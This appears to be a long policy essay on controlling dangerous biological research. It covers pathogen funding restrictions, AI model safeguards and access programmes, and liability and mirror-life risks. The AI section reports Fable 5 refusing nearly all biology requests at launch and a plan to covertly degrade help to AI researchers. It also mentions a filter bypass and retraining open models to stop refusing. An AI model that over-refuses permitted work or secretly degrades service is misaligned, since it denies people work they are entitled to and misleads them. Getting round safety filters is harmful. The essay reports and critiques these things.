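Elizabeth Casman, who led the analysis, said in The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that the cost of a paper rose perhaps fivefold for anthrax and twofold for Ebola. But the cost of a *Klebsiella* paper also rose by half, though the laws did not apply to it. If the same trend affected all three organisms, the increase beyond it was about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

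Even those smaller figures may not measure the effect of the laws. The anthrax attacks also brought much new money into the field. Some of it may have paid for equipment or for newcomers who needed years to produce results, and the best projects may already have had funding. *Klebsiella* research had no comparable boom, so comparing the fields cannot separate the effect of the money from the effect of the rules. Morse adds that the study did not account for changes in the type of research or for the cost of animal experiments in high containment. The big difference between anthrax and Ebola is another reason for caution, because the same laws applied to both.

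The total number of anthrax and Ebola papers rose markedly after the laws, so the laws did not shut the field down. More new scientists entered the field than before, but many soon left. The study did not find this pattern in *Klebsiella* research. Some of those who left may have been students who changed subject after their degrees. International collaboration declined for anthrax but not for Ebola.

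Of researchers working with select agents who were surveyed in 2004 and 2005, about 40% said they had spent research money on security upgrades, and more than 20% said the rules affected collaboration. In interviews, scientists complained about paperwork and slow transfers of samples. Yet in a later survey, 93.4% agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and respondents considered staff vetting the most effective part of the regulations. Some of the burden comes from the laboratories' owners. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* notes that government agencies added stricter programmes of their own.

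### What the recent restrictions have cost

The 2014 pause may have affected only 18 projects, too few for a study like the one by Dias and colleagues. The more recent restrictions have stopped more work, but the evidence so far is mainly counts and complaints.

Forty projects that NIH suspended in 2025 were still on hold in summer 2026, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* news story. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and usually responds to antibiotics. Others studied antibodies against deadly viruses without using the viruses themselves. NIH later suspended at least several more projects.

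In a letter published by the American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025), 40 organisations warned that the suspensions could drive researchers out of their fields. They said NIH had stopped tuberculosis experiments that scientists had done safely for more than 40 years. The letter gives no figures for departures, and any departures would be difficult to attribute to this order. Kim (2026), in *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show*, describes much wider disruption at NIH, so a virologist who left in 2026 may have had several reasons.

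The time institutions spend on the new rules is also unknown. One hour of annual training for 1,000 researchers would total about half of one person's working year, which a large university could easily absorb. A full risk assessment and a 90-day wait would be a much greater burden for the few projects that needed outside review, especially if a student's degree depended on the result.

The amount of money in suspended grants is a poor measure of the research's value. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, so a treatment that prevented a tenth of those deaths would save at least 270 lives for each day it arrived sooner. Most basic research never leads to such a treatment, but a small chance that a suspension would delay one could outweigh the cost of the grants.

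The possible benefit of the suspensions is also large. If 40 grants were worth $500,000 each a year, they would total $20 million. A single project with a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of starting a $1 trillion pandemic would cause $100 million of expected harm a year. Stopping all 40 could therefore be worthwhile if even one was that dangerous and the others had only modest value. But a reviewer who could identify that project would provide the same protection and let the other 39 continue. This is a good reason to fault NIH's leaders for refusing to let specialists shorten the list, at least after the first few weeks.

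### Do vague rules discourage safe research?

Lipsitch has long wanted stricter controls, yet he told *Science* that the 2026 policy's possible effects "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall said she thought the policy was meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reproduces both comments. Gronvall added that researchers often do an experiment because they cannot predict its result. ASM (2026) calls the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research ambiguous, and objects to combining broad definitions with heavy penalties.

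The penalties can make a university avoid even safe work. Suppose it receives $200 million a year in federal life sciences grants, and a harmless tuberculosis study would bring in another $500,000 a year. If there is one chance in 1,000 that officials later call the study dangerous and ban the university from those grants for the full five years, the expected loss is $1 million, or two years of the study's funding. The full penalty may be very unlikely for an honest mistake, but a university lawyer has little to gain from taking the risk.

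Supporters of tighter rules think ASM exaggerates the problem. *More ASM propaganda*, a post by the campaign group Biosafety Now, accuses the society of blurring the line between ordinary and dangerous gain-of-function research. It also says that ASM, which publishes scientific journals, ignores the risk that published methods could help hostile states. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the government's summary of the policy, says the policy is not meant to impede basic research and does not prohibit essential medical products.

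Those assurances are less convincing because the suspended projects include so much tuberculosis and antibody research. However, NIH suspended them under the 2025 order, and the new review body could release many of them. Agencies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing examples of permitted experiments and giving binding answers before a scientist applies. A scientist who disclosed everything and followed such an answer should not face a penalty if the agency later reverses it.

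### Where restricted research might go

There is little evidence that funding controls drive research abroad or toward private money, as critics often warn. Anthrax researchers collaborated less with foreigners after 2002, but that does not show that foreign laboratories took over American work. A scientist who moves also needs a suitable laboratory, and high-containment laboratories are scarce.

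Moving to private money is easier in one respect, because the scientist can stay in the same lab. A university that receives federal life sciences money must check all its projects against the 2026 definitions and report risky privately funded ones each year, but the policy only encourages it to stop them. A charity could therefore still pay for an experiment that the government refuses to fund. Institutions without federal money need not report anything, though the government warns that ignoring the rules may hurt their chances of later grants.

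According to the policy, stopping privately funded work would require a new law. Until one passes, the policy's effect on total risk depends on how much of the banned research private sponsors would fund. Few may want to pay for an expensive flu experiment with no obvious product, but the privately funded synthesis of horsepox shows that some will back work most scientists would avoid. Research that moved to a laboratory with weaker oversight would probably become more dangerous, so even a small shift could cancel part of the policy's benefit.

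### Would the banned work prevent pandemics?

The American Society for Microbiology argues that the prohibition will leave the country less able to detect and treat new diseases. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that he would rather spend money on safer facilities and training (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). This would reduce accidents, but it would not stop someone outside the lab from misusing a published method.

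The argument is stronger for some of the seven outcomes than for others. Doctors need to know which mutations make a pathogen resistant to a drug, and those mutations will often appear in patients anyway. Making a bird flu virus spread between mammals has a much less certain benefit, since the same strain may never arise naturally. Lipsitch and Inglesby proposed that funders compare such an experiment with what safer flu research would achieve for the same money. The 2026 policy calls for weighing possible medical benefits against the harm, but it does so in a footnote to a definition that leads to an outright ban, so it is unclear how a reviewer should apply both the weighing and the ban.

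A similar dispute concerns the search for unknown viruses. In October 2026, NIH revived a network that studies emerging diseases but barred it from looking for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers said the ban conflicted with the network's mission, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026). Opponents of virus hunting think a catalogue of dangerous viruses would help attackers more than vaccine makers. Monitoring people who fall ill near wildlife avoids most of that danger, but detects a virus only after it has infected someone.

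### The case for one independent agency

Before the 2026 policy, funding agencies largely judged the risks of projects they wanted to support. Some scientists have called for an independent agency to judge these risks instead, much as Posner proposed for physics. An agency with no research programme to defend would have less reason to play down a danger. It would also give every funder the same answer, so a scientist could not look for the most lenient funder.

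The new review body is only partly independent of the funding agencies, which set it up and can reject its advice. A future president could also abolish it. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, therefore overstates the change when he says that funders will no longer assess their own work.

The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board, whose approval federal agencies would need before funding high-risk research. A Senate committee sent the bill to the full Senate in September 2025. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress enacts it first.

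Opponents fear that tighter rules would stifle valuable research without making anyone safer. A single board could also be slow, and its mistakes would affect the whole country. If it wrongly rejected a vaccine study, no other federal funder could fund it. Political appointments could make the board's decisions change from one administration to the next. Fixed terms, published reasons and a right of appeal would reduce these problems, but the board would still need specialists, many of whom have worked in the fields they would judge.

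The proposed independent board would review only federal funding, so privately funded research would still fall outside its review. The select agent laws apply to any laboratory that holds a listed pathogen, whoever pays for its research. Congress could take the same approach to dangerous experiments by requiring a licence to do them, instead of placing conditions on grants.

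## Access to AI models and biological data

Licences and grant conditions apply to laboratory work, but scientists now do much of their planning with AI models. A few companies run the most capable models and can see who uses them. Many other models are free to download, and nobody tracks the copies.

### Two kinds of model

A general AI model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, learns from text, images and software code. It can explain a method, suggest why an experiment failed and write programs to analyse the results. This saves an expert time and gives a novice some of the help an experienced colleague would provide. A biological design tool proposes new sequences. It can offer an expert a molecule nobody has made before, but does not explain how to make or test it.

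A general model might therefore let more people attempt attacks that experts already know how to carry out, while a design tool might let a skilled team make something more dangerous than anything found in nature.

General models can now also operate design tools. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a test in which the company gave its Mythos 5.1 model open-source design tools and asked for proteins that would bind to 12 targets, an early step in developing many drugs. Outside laboratories found that nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. A check on the general model can therefore limit some of what people do with free design tools. But once an improved tool is public, people can use it without the model, so the check doesn't apply. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that a general model sped up more than 30 open-source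 tools about fourfold on average, and the company is publishing the faster code for anyone to use.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) is the most informative study of whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus common in gene therapy.

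Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use only the internet. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group had produced them.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
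| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among those who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. The AI group also got further before failing and had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows careful hand technique. Over the weeks, the AI users lost some confidence in the models, while the people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

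The main result is only weak evidence that AI makes no difference, because just nine people completed the core tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Across all the tasks combined, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. So AI may have helped people a good deal or slightly hindered them, but it probably did not triple their chances of success.

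The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, both of which an attacker would have to do, and it tested models that are now well over a year old.

### What newer tests show

Tests on computers show much stronger results. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that leading AI agents already match or exceed human experts on a set of tasks that require both biology and programming. In the same study, an OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA successfully. A person who can send instructions to such a robot has less need for the manual skills that the novices lacked. But a single success at a routine step does not show that a robot could carry out a whole project.

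Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) concludes that Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026, could give malicious users abilities they could not get elsewhere. The biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* (mattsbiodefense, 2026) reports that in tests of Mythos 5, a less restricted version, general biologists using the model matched specialists and did an estimated 72.5 working days of analysis in 16 hours. Those biologists already had training, so the result is weak evidence about what novices could do. In September, Anthropic judged that the more capable Mythos 5.1 was still below the next risk level in its safety policy.

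The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is more reassuring. It concludes that neither Beam, a model from the AI company Reflection, nor Kimi K3, an existing model, gave novices material help in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Reflection tested whether Beam helped novices more than Kimi K3 did by having them write plans, which reviewers checked for 14 features that a successful plan would need. The report also says that the sample was small, one result was extreme and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. A study like that could easily miss a real effect, and comparing two models is a poor way to find out whether either is dangerous.

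Using an existing model as the benchmark can also make each new model look acceptable because it helps only slightly more than the last, even as the total help keeps growing. Ten releases that each added 10% would multiply the total by about 2.6.

Reflection has begun laboratory trials of more capable models. Until someone publishes a large trial of that kind, the effect of 2026 models on a novice's laboratory work will remain uncertain. The computer tests suggest that Hong and colleagues' estimate is too low for these models, but they don't show by how much.

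### Filters, monitoring and vetted access

Companies that run a model on their own computers can control what each user gets from it. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and answers. When a classifier flags one in Fable 5, the request goes to Opus 5, which has weaker biological abilities.

Fable 5 launched with nearly all biology requests blocked, because useful and harmful requests can look alike. For example, vaccine makers may need to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from a component of snake venom. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier and cut biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 can now answer most questions about symptoms or laboratory results, but it still does not handle professional work in virology, toxicology or molecular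 design.

The company can also look for suspicious patterns over time. At launch, Anthropic required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the filters. Businesses disliked this, and under a newer system they will store the data themselves and, by default, carry out any human review. That should work for a hospital with one reckless employee, but it is a much weaker safeguard against misuse by the people running the organisation.

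Professional biologists need another route. OpenAI offers one to selected institutions, which OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes. It works as follows:

1. An institution that already has a service agreement with OpenAI asks its account representative for an application.
2. OpenAI considers the institution's biosafety, security and governance, and what it wants to use the models for.
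3. If OpenAI approves, its models give more detailed answers on subjects with both helpful and harmful uses. They still refuse to help with weapons.
4. OpenAI continues to monitor the account for abuse, and its ordinary usage policies still apply.
5. OpenAI can end the arrangement by restoring the standard filters, since the models run on computers it controls.

The description includes no grounds for withdrawing access, no notice period and no right of appeal. It does not mention reporting suspicious users to the authorities, so a customer OpenAI turned away could try another company. A scientist whose college has no contract with OpenAI cannot apply, whereas DNA suppliers may accept references from researchers without a university post.

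OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is a separate application that covers the company's main models and directs those who need its most capable biology model to GPT-Rosalind. When OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind in April, it limited access to organisations with legitimate research and strong security, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by the end of the summer, but in September only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1.

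### Withholding data

Developers can also keep dangerous information out of a model's training data. Evo 2, one of the models that generated working virus genomes, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants. Axios reports that over 100 scientists from several countries want stricter limits on which biological data developers may use for training.

One way to control access to biological data is to divide it into tiers. Most data would stay open. A researcher who wanted results linking a pathogen's genes to how easily it spreads might have to prove their identity and explain their purpose. For the most sensitive results, they might have to run the analysis on a secure computer and take away only the answer. These controls would work best for new experimental results, because public databases have held many pathogen genomes for years and copies exist worldwide.

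Withholding data from a model also works only while the data remain hard to obtain, because someone with a copy of the model could otherwise train it on the missing data.

### How well these inputs work as control points

The five tests of a good control point give different answers for general models, design tools and data.

| Test | General models run by a company | Downloadable design tools | Sensitive pathogen data |
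|---|---|---|---|
| Does dangerous work need it? | No, but it can save time and replace some expertise | Mainly for new designs | Mainly for training a model to predict dangerous traits |
| Are there few suppliers? | Yes, for the most capable models | No | For new results, often |
| Are substitutes poor? | For a limited time | No | Only if the data are not already public |
| Can someone recognise harmful use? | Sometimes, from a series of requests | No, because nobody sees the use | Rarely, without checking the user |
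| Is the burden light? | For most users, but not for biologists | Yes, because there are no checks | If the restrictions cover little data |

Access to downloadable models is hard to control because anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it acquires during training, can run it on their own computer. The developer cannot see what users ask or close their accounts, and users can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. If the developer later discovers a danger, it can remove the file from its website, but copies already downloaded will keep working.

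Publishing weights is therefore an irreversible decision of the kind Arrow and Fisher studied, because a company cannot take them back. A company that keeps a model on its own computers for a year can still publish the weights afterwards, once it knows more about the risks.

Keeping one model private delays access to its capabilities for only a limited time, however. In the Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic 'Fable' saga proves* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier estimates that other leading models are no more than a few months behind Anthropic's, and open models less than a year behind. A year could still be useful, because the new American rules on DNA purchases take full effect in October 2027 and it would be better if the most capable models became freely downloadable after that date. Goldsmith, writing for the Pacific Forum, argues that governments have largely neglected the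 biological risk from open models and that the United States and China both have an interest in managing it.

Rules based on a model's size can miss biological design tools, which are often small. President Biden's 2023 order on AI addressed this by setting a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences (Peppin et al., 2025), but President Trump revoked the order.

### The interruption of Fable 5

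The same control that lets a company withdraw a model from an attacker can also cut off scientists. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that it had to disable both models for everyone to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

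The dispute concerned computer security, not biology. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's filters and find flaws in software. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), officials were worried about Chinese access to Mythos, and a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly added to the alarm. Peter Swire, an expert on privacy and security law, told Scientific American that the government's real aim was to stop everyone, including Americans, from using the models.

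Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent legal process based on technical facts. It also argued that nobody could currently build a model with filters that were impossible to bypass, so applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

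The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that access began to return the next day. The interruption had lasted 19 days.

The return changed little for biologists. In July mattsbiodefense still could not get Fable 5 to do anything related to biology, including interpreting a chemical measurement. In *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, the biology writer Cremieux had called the company's approach poorly executed and accused it of fear-mongering. That criticism has some force, since Anthropic's later changes imply that most of the requests it originally diverted were safe to answer. In its defence, the company says it would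 otherwise have held the whole model back for weeks or months.

Researchers were already complaining about their dependence on Anthropic before the shutdown. The company had planned to make Fable 5 less helpful to people developing advanced AI models, without telling them when it did so. Fortune (2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called this appalling. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limits visible. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Lambert argues that academics and non-profit researchers should have access without the safeguards, and says the affair made him more determined to keep open AI research alive.

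Unrestricted access for every academic would go too far in biology, where an insider with a university post is one of the hardest threats to detect. But Lambert is right about researchers' dependence on a few suppliers. Having few suppliers makes access to a model easy to control, but it also meant that a single order could cut off every user of Fable 5 within hours. A laboratory that has built its work around one model needs a substitute ready. Companies and governments could reduce the harm by explaining their decisions, giving notice where it is safe, and offering a quick appeal. Scientists can reasonably ask Anthropic for the same kind of transparent process that it requested from the government.

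### When three organisations share the work

Suppose a researcher uses one company's AI model to plan an experiment, a second company makes the DNA, and a laboratory runs the experiment and causes an outbreak. NTI points out that the developer knows what the model can do, the researcher knows the purpose of the experiment, and the laboratory controls the work. Each could have taken some precaution, so a court would have to decide how to divide the damages.

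Dividing damages among organisations can weaken each one's reason to be careful. In a hypothetical case involving an AI developer and two other organisations, an outbreak would cost $900 million, and a $5 million safeguard on the AI model would cut its probability from 2% to 1%. The safeguard would prevent $9 million of expected harm. But if the three organisations always split the damages equally, the developer would save only $3 million in expected damages, less than the safeguard's cost, so it would not add it. Making the developer pay for everything would solve that problem, but it would remove the other two organisations' reason to be careful.

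Negligence can work better here. If courts expected the safeguard and the other two organisations had been careful, a developer that left it out would owe the full $900 million. Its expected liability would be $18 million, so it would spend the $5 million on the safeguard. But courts would need to know what proper care means for a new technology. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) proposes that NIST create an accreditation and certification programme to clarify this.

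The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, wants tougher rules, including strict liability for the most capable general AI systems. For a less capable group of systems, it would presume the developer was negligent unless the developer proved otherwise. It also wants joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the whole sum from any one responsible organisation. If the laboratory in the example could pay only $50 million and the DNA company only $100 million, the developer would have to pay the remaining $750 million instead of its $300 million share.

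### Should developers be liable?

The best argument for making developers liable is that they can prevent harm cheaply. A better filter reduces the risk from all of a model's users at once, while a laboratory can make only its own work safer. Large AI companies can also pay far more in damages than most laboratories, though not enough to cover the harm from a pandemic. A developer that profits from a model while others bear the risk has the same incentive problem as a laboratory that runs a dangerous experiment.

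Proving that a model caused a particular success would be hard, however. Suppose AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, as Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical task. Of every 14 successes with AI, ten would have happened anyway, so the chance that the model was responsible for any one of them is about 29%. That is too low for a claimant who must show that the model was more likely than not responsible. Statistics like these could support a claim only if the model more than doubled the chance of success, although records of the model's answers might settle an individual case.

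Liability could also make companies refuse more harmless requests, as Ramakrishnan warns. A company that feared ruinous lawsuits might never relax a filter as broad as the one Fable 5 had at launch. A negligence rule reduces this danger if a company that meets a clear standard can answer ordinary scientists without fear of liability.

Recent lawsuits also raise the question of what companies should do with the information they collect. NTI describes a September 2026 case from British Columbia alleging that OpenAI failed to tell the police about threats on its platform before a mass shooting. If such claims succeed, companies will have more reason to report alarming biology requests. But they may also have a reason to monitor less, or to publish a model's weights so that they can't see how people use it. Punishing only the companies that monitor for dangerous requests would make things worse,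 so any duty to report should come with a duty to monitor.

The RAND study *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) asked 24 American specialists to assess 11 kinds of legal and policy measure over three rounds. The specialists doubted that most of the measures were desirable or feasible, and grew more sceptical about feasibility with each round. They preferred voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. They considered mandatory audits and mandatory safety standards among the least promising measures.

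The Belfer Center recommends a market of government-licensed private auditors who would enforce biological safeguards in the most advanced models, which is close to what those specialists rejected. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues discuss liability for the biological risks of AI models only in a three-page appendix. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* proposes protecting developers from some liability claims if they let independent evaluators test their models and then deal with the risks the tests reveal.

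The RAND results should not count heavily against such plans. The specialists answered in January and February 2025, when they thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely for five to ten years. Sixteen months later, the government used an export law to take one of the world's most capable models offline in an afternoon. That was far from comprehensive regulation, but it gives less reason to assume that the government will let AI companies set their own rules.

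## Mirror organisms: preventing a first creation

No mirror organisms exist, so no one relies on them, and a ban on making one would do little harm to science. Controls on synthetic DNA, pathogen samples or AI models, by contrast, have to allow access for the many scientists who need them for ordinary work. It is harder to decide whether to restrict the earlier steps toward a mirror organism, because chemists already make mirror-image molecules for good reasons.

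### Why a mirror bacterium might spread

Molecules in living things work by fitting together, and their handedness affects what fits. An enzyme that cuts a natural protein usually cannot bind the mirror version, much as a left-handed glove does not fit a right hand. Inside a mirror bacterium, everything would still fit because every part would be reversed, so the mismatch would appear only when the bacterium interacted with other organisms.

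When an ordinary bacterium enters the body, immune cells cut up its proteins and display the pieces, which helps other cells make antibodies. Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Bacteria regularly get in through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. Mirror bacteria would probably enter the same way but might then multiply unchecked. They might not need to adapt specially to a host, so they could infect an unusually wide range of animals, and perhaps plants.

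Mirror bacteria would also have fewer natural enemies outside the body. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, many of the microbes that eat bacteria might not eat them, and most of the antibiotics that rival microbes release might not work. Food would be harder to find because many nutrients also have a handedness, but common bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow on only nutrients that have none. Adamala and colleagues compare a mirror bacterium to an invasive species with few predators. They cannot rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

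A laboratory could try to make its mirror bacteria depend on a nutrient not found in nature, so that any that escaped would starve. Adamala and colleagues think this safeguard is not enough, because the bacteria might evolve a way around it, another team could remove it once a working strain existed, and staff might make a mistake. Mirror antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some people and farms, but nobody could deploy them in every ecosystem. The benefits of mirror bacteria also look small, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules in other ways.

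At first, most of the 38 scientists doubted that the danger was serious, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. Their change of mind makes the warning more credible, but much of the evidence for it is indirect.

### Doubts about the danger and the date

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, thinks the evidence for immune evasion is weak. According to Ireland, he points out that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He adds that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness and that chemists could fairly easily make mirror versions of others.

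Ting Zhu, who studies mirror molecules at Westlake University in Hangzhou, raises another doubt in a *Nature* article (Zhu, 2025). Bacteria contain complex sugars called glycans, whose handedness varies more in nature than that of proteins or DNA. The immune system might therefore react more strongly to a whole mirror bacterium than to a mirror protein alone.

Antibiotics could save patients but would do little for forests or wild animals. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) also reports computer simulations suggesting that few existing antibiotics would work. The evidence on immunity matters more, and scientists can improve it safely. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has identified questions that researchers can study without making it easier to create a mirror organism, and it funds such work through grants. The results could raise or lower estimates of the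 danger, but tests on separate molecules cannot fully show how a living mirror bacterium would behave in a lung or a field.

Scientists are also a long way from making a mirror cell. Sebastian Oehm, a co-author of the 2024 warning, told Ireland that it would require mirror versions of all the parts a cell needs and a method for assembling them into a living cell. Nobody has either, and nobody has yet built even an ordinary self-reproducing cell from separate molecules. Zhu's group spent nearly four years making a mirror protein fragment of about 470 units, the longest anyone had reported by September 2025.

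RAND (Glickstein and colleagues) estimates that the first mirror organism is ten to 30 years away. Two of the 38 scientists give the same range in Think Global Health, so RAND may be repeating their figure instead of confirming it independently. *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, in The Scientist, puts the cost at about half a billion dollars. Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that a concentrated effort and technical advances could shorten the timeline.

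### Why damages would come too late

Suppose a laboratory plans to spend $500 million on building a mirror bacterium, with a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. As in Weil's example, the expected harm is about $80 billion, which is 160 times the project's budget and far more than the laboratory could pay. Charging the laboratory the full amount would stop the project, but a ban would also stop it and wouldn't require agreement on the probability.

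Weil's punitive damages would not help much either, because the first harmful accident with a mirror bacterium might already be the catastrophe. Liability also deters only people who recognise the danger. A University of Minnesota biologist who used to work on mirror cells describes this problem in a letter in *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* (Issues in Science and Technology). The biologist was working on one part of the research and had no training in how a mirror cell might affect health or ecosystems. The biologist turned against the work only after other people presented the evidence, and says it was luck that the problem was caught in time.

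Insurance could work a little better. At a US workshop in September 2025, the bioethicist Alta Charo suggested that insurers could influence where high-risk work happens and what precautions researchers take, or prevent the work by refusing cover (summarised in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology*, 2026). A refusal would take effect before the experiment, so it would act as an access control. It would not stop a government that paid for its own programme and needed no insurance.

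### Four places to check

A ban on mirror organisms needs a way to detect people who are close to creating one. Four inputs could serve as control points, but all have harmless uses.

| Input | Who uses it harmlessly | Is supply concentrated? |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Chemists who study mirror molecules; biologists trying to build ordinary cells from parts | Fairly, since few funders could pay for a whole mirror-cell programme |
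| Long pieces of mirror DNA | Researchers in basic biology and data storage | Probably, because long pieces are still hard to make |
| Mirror ribosomes, which would make mirror proteins | Drug developers, if anyone succeeds in making one | Yes, since few groups have the skills and nobody has a finished one |
| Mirror building blocks for DNA and RNA | Drug companies and academic chemists | Unknown |

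Grants are the easiest place to start because governments have already paid for this research. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a team that wanted to design, build and safely deploy mirror cells. Chinese and European public funders supported related projects. Several American funders have since said they will not fund attempts to create mirror life, and the White House policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for creating a mirror organism. Britain's main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that someone might misuse.

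At half a billion dollars, a mirror bacterium would take 125 grants the size of the American one. A funder would surely notice a single application for a programme that large, but much of the work is done for other purposes. Biologists trying to build an ordinary cell are also developing some of the methods for building a mirror one, and drug researchers are making some of the components. As they succeed, the remaining cost falls. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* warns that this would widen the range of people who might try. Refusing grants for the final step is therefore most useful while the earlier steps are unfinished.

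DNA suppliers could check for large amounts of mirror genetic material. Short pieces of it are useful in drugs and sensors, and Zhu expects mirror DNA to store information well because it resists decay. Adamala and colleagues want to prevent anyone from producing a whole mirror genome, or a set of genes or proteins sufficient to build a mirror cell. Ireland describes a possible legal limit that would let companies sell mirror DNA containing a few genes but nothing resembling a large part of a genome.

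Ordinary synthesis screening would need a new rule for mirror organisms. Its software looks for genes from dangerous pathogens, but a mirror bacterium could be dangerous even if the natural bacterium it copied was harmless. A supplier would have to consider the handedness of the order and how much of a genome it contained. That should be fairly easy, since the supplier has to know the handedness to make the product. Checking the sequence would also help to distinguish genes from data storage, because a cell could not use stored text or images as genes.

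A mirror ribosome is harder to control through sales because nobody sells one. Ribosomes read a cell's genetic instructions and build its proteins. Each contains more than 50 proteins as well as folded RNA, and Zhu's group has been trying to make a simplified mirror version since 2016. A working one could make large quantities of mirror proteins for drug research. For now, funders and universities could monitor the few groups with the necessary skills. Once someone published a reliable method, many more laboratories might be able to follow it, and this control would be permanently weakened.

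The last option is to monitor sales of mirror building blocks and short strands, as Adamala and colleagues suggest considering. Whether this would work depends partly on how many companies sell them, and nobody appears to have published a count. The Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* finds that a small number of providers and countries dominate complex gene synthesis, but this finding concerns ordinary DNA. A government could cheaply commission a census of mirror suppliers, and should do so before designing a monitoring system. Even with few suppliers, a large order might come from a drug company preparing for a clinical trial, so sales records could give officials reason to ask about an order but would rarely be enough to establish its purpose.

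### The dispute over where to stop

Oehm thinks mirror life is easier to regulate than many technologies because mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are the reverse. Almost everyone in the debate would protect work on the molecules and forbid making the bacteria, but they disagree about the steps in between, especially the mirror ribosome.

Zhu argues that restrictions on basic research would be premature. Dozens of mirror molecules are in development as drugs for cancer, infections and other diseases, partly because the body breaks them down slowly and reacts to them only mildly. He thinks a mirror ribosome would greatly speed up this work. He also suggests other uses, such as calorie-free sweeteners and enzymes that break down plastic. If governments halted research over a danger this remote, he says, they would have to do the same across biotechnology,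 physics and computer science.

He would instead update the rules as knowledge grows, with a checkpoint when someone first builds an ordinary self-reproducing cell from biological parts. A mirror cell would be much harder to make, so he expects governments to have enough time to act after that checkpoint. He does want to prohibit the creation of dangerous molecules or organisms of either handedness. He is also working with more than a dozen other scientists on voluntary limits.

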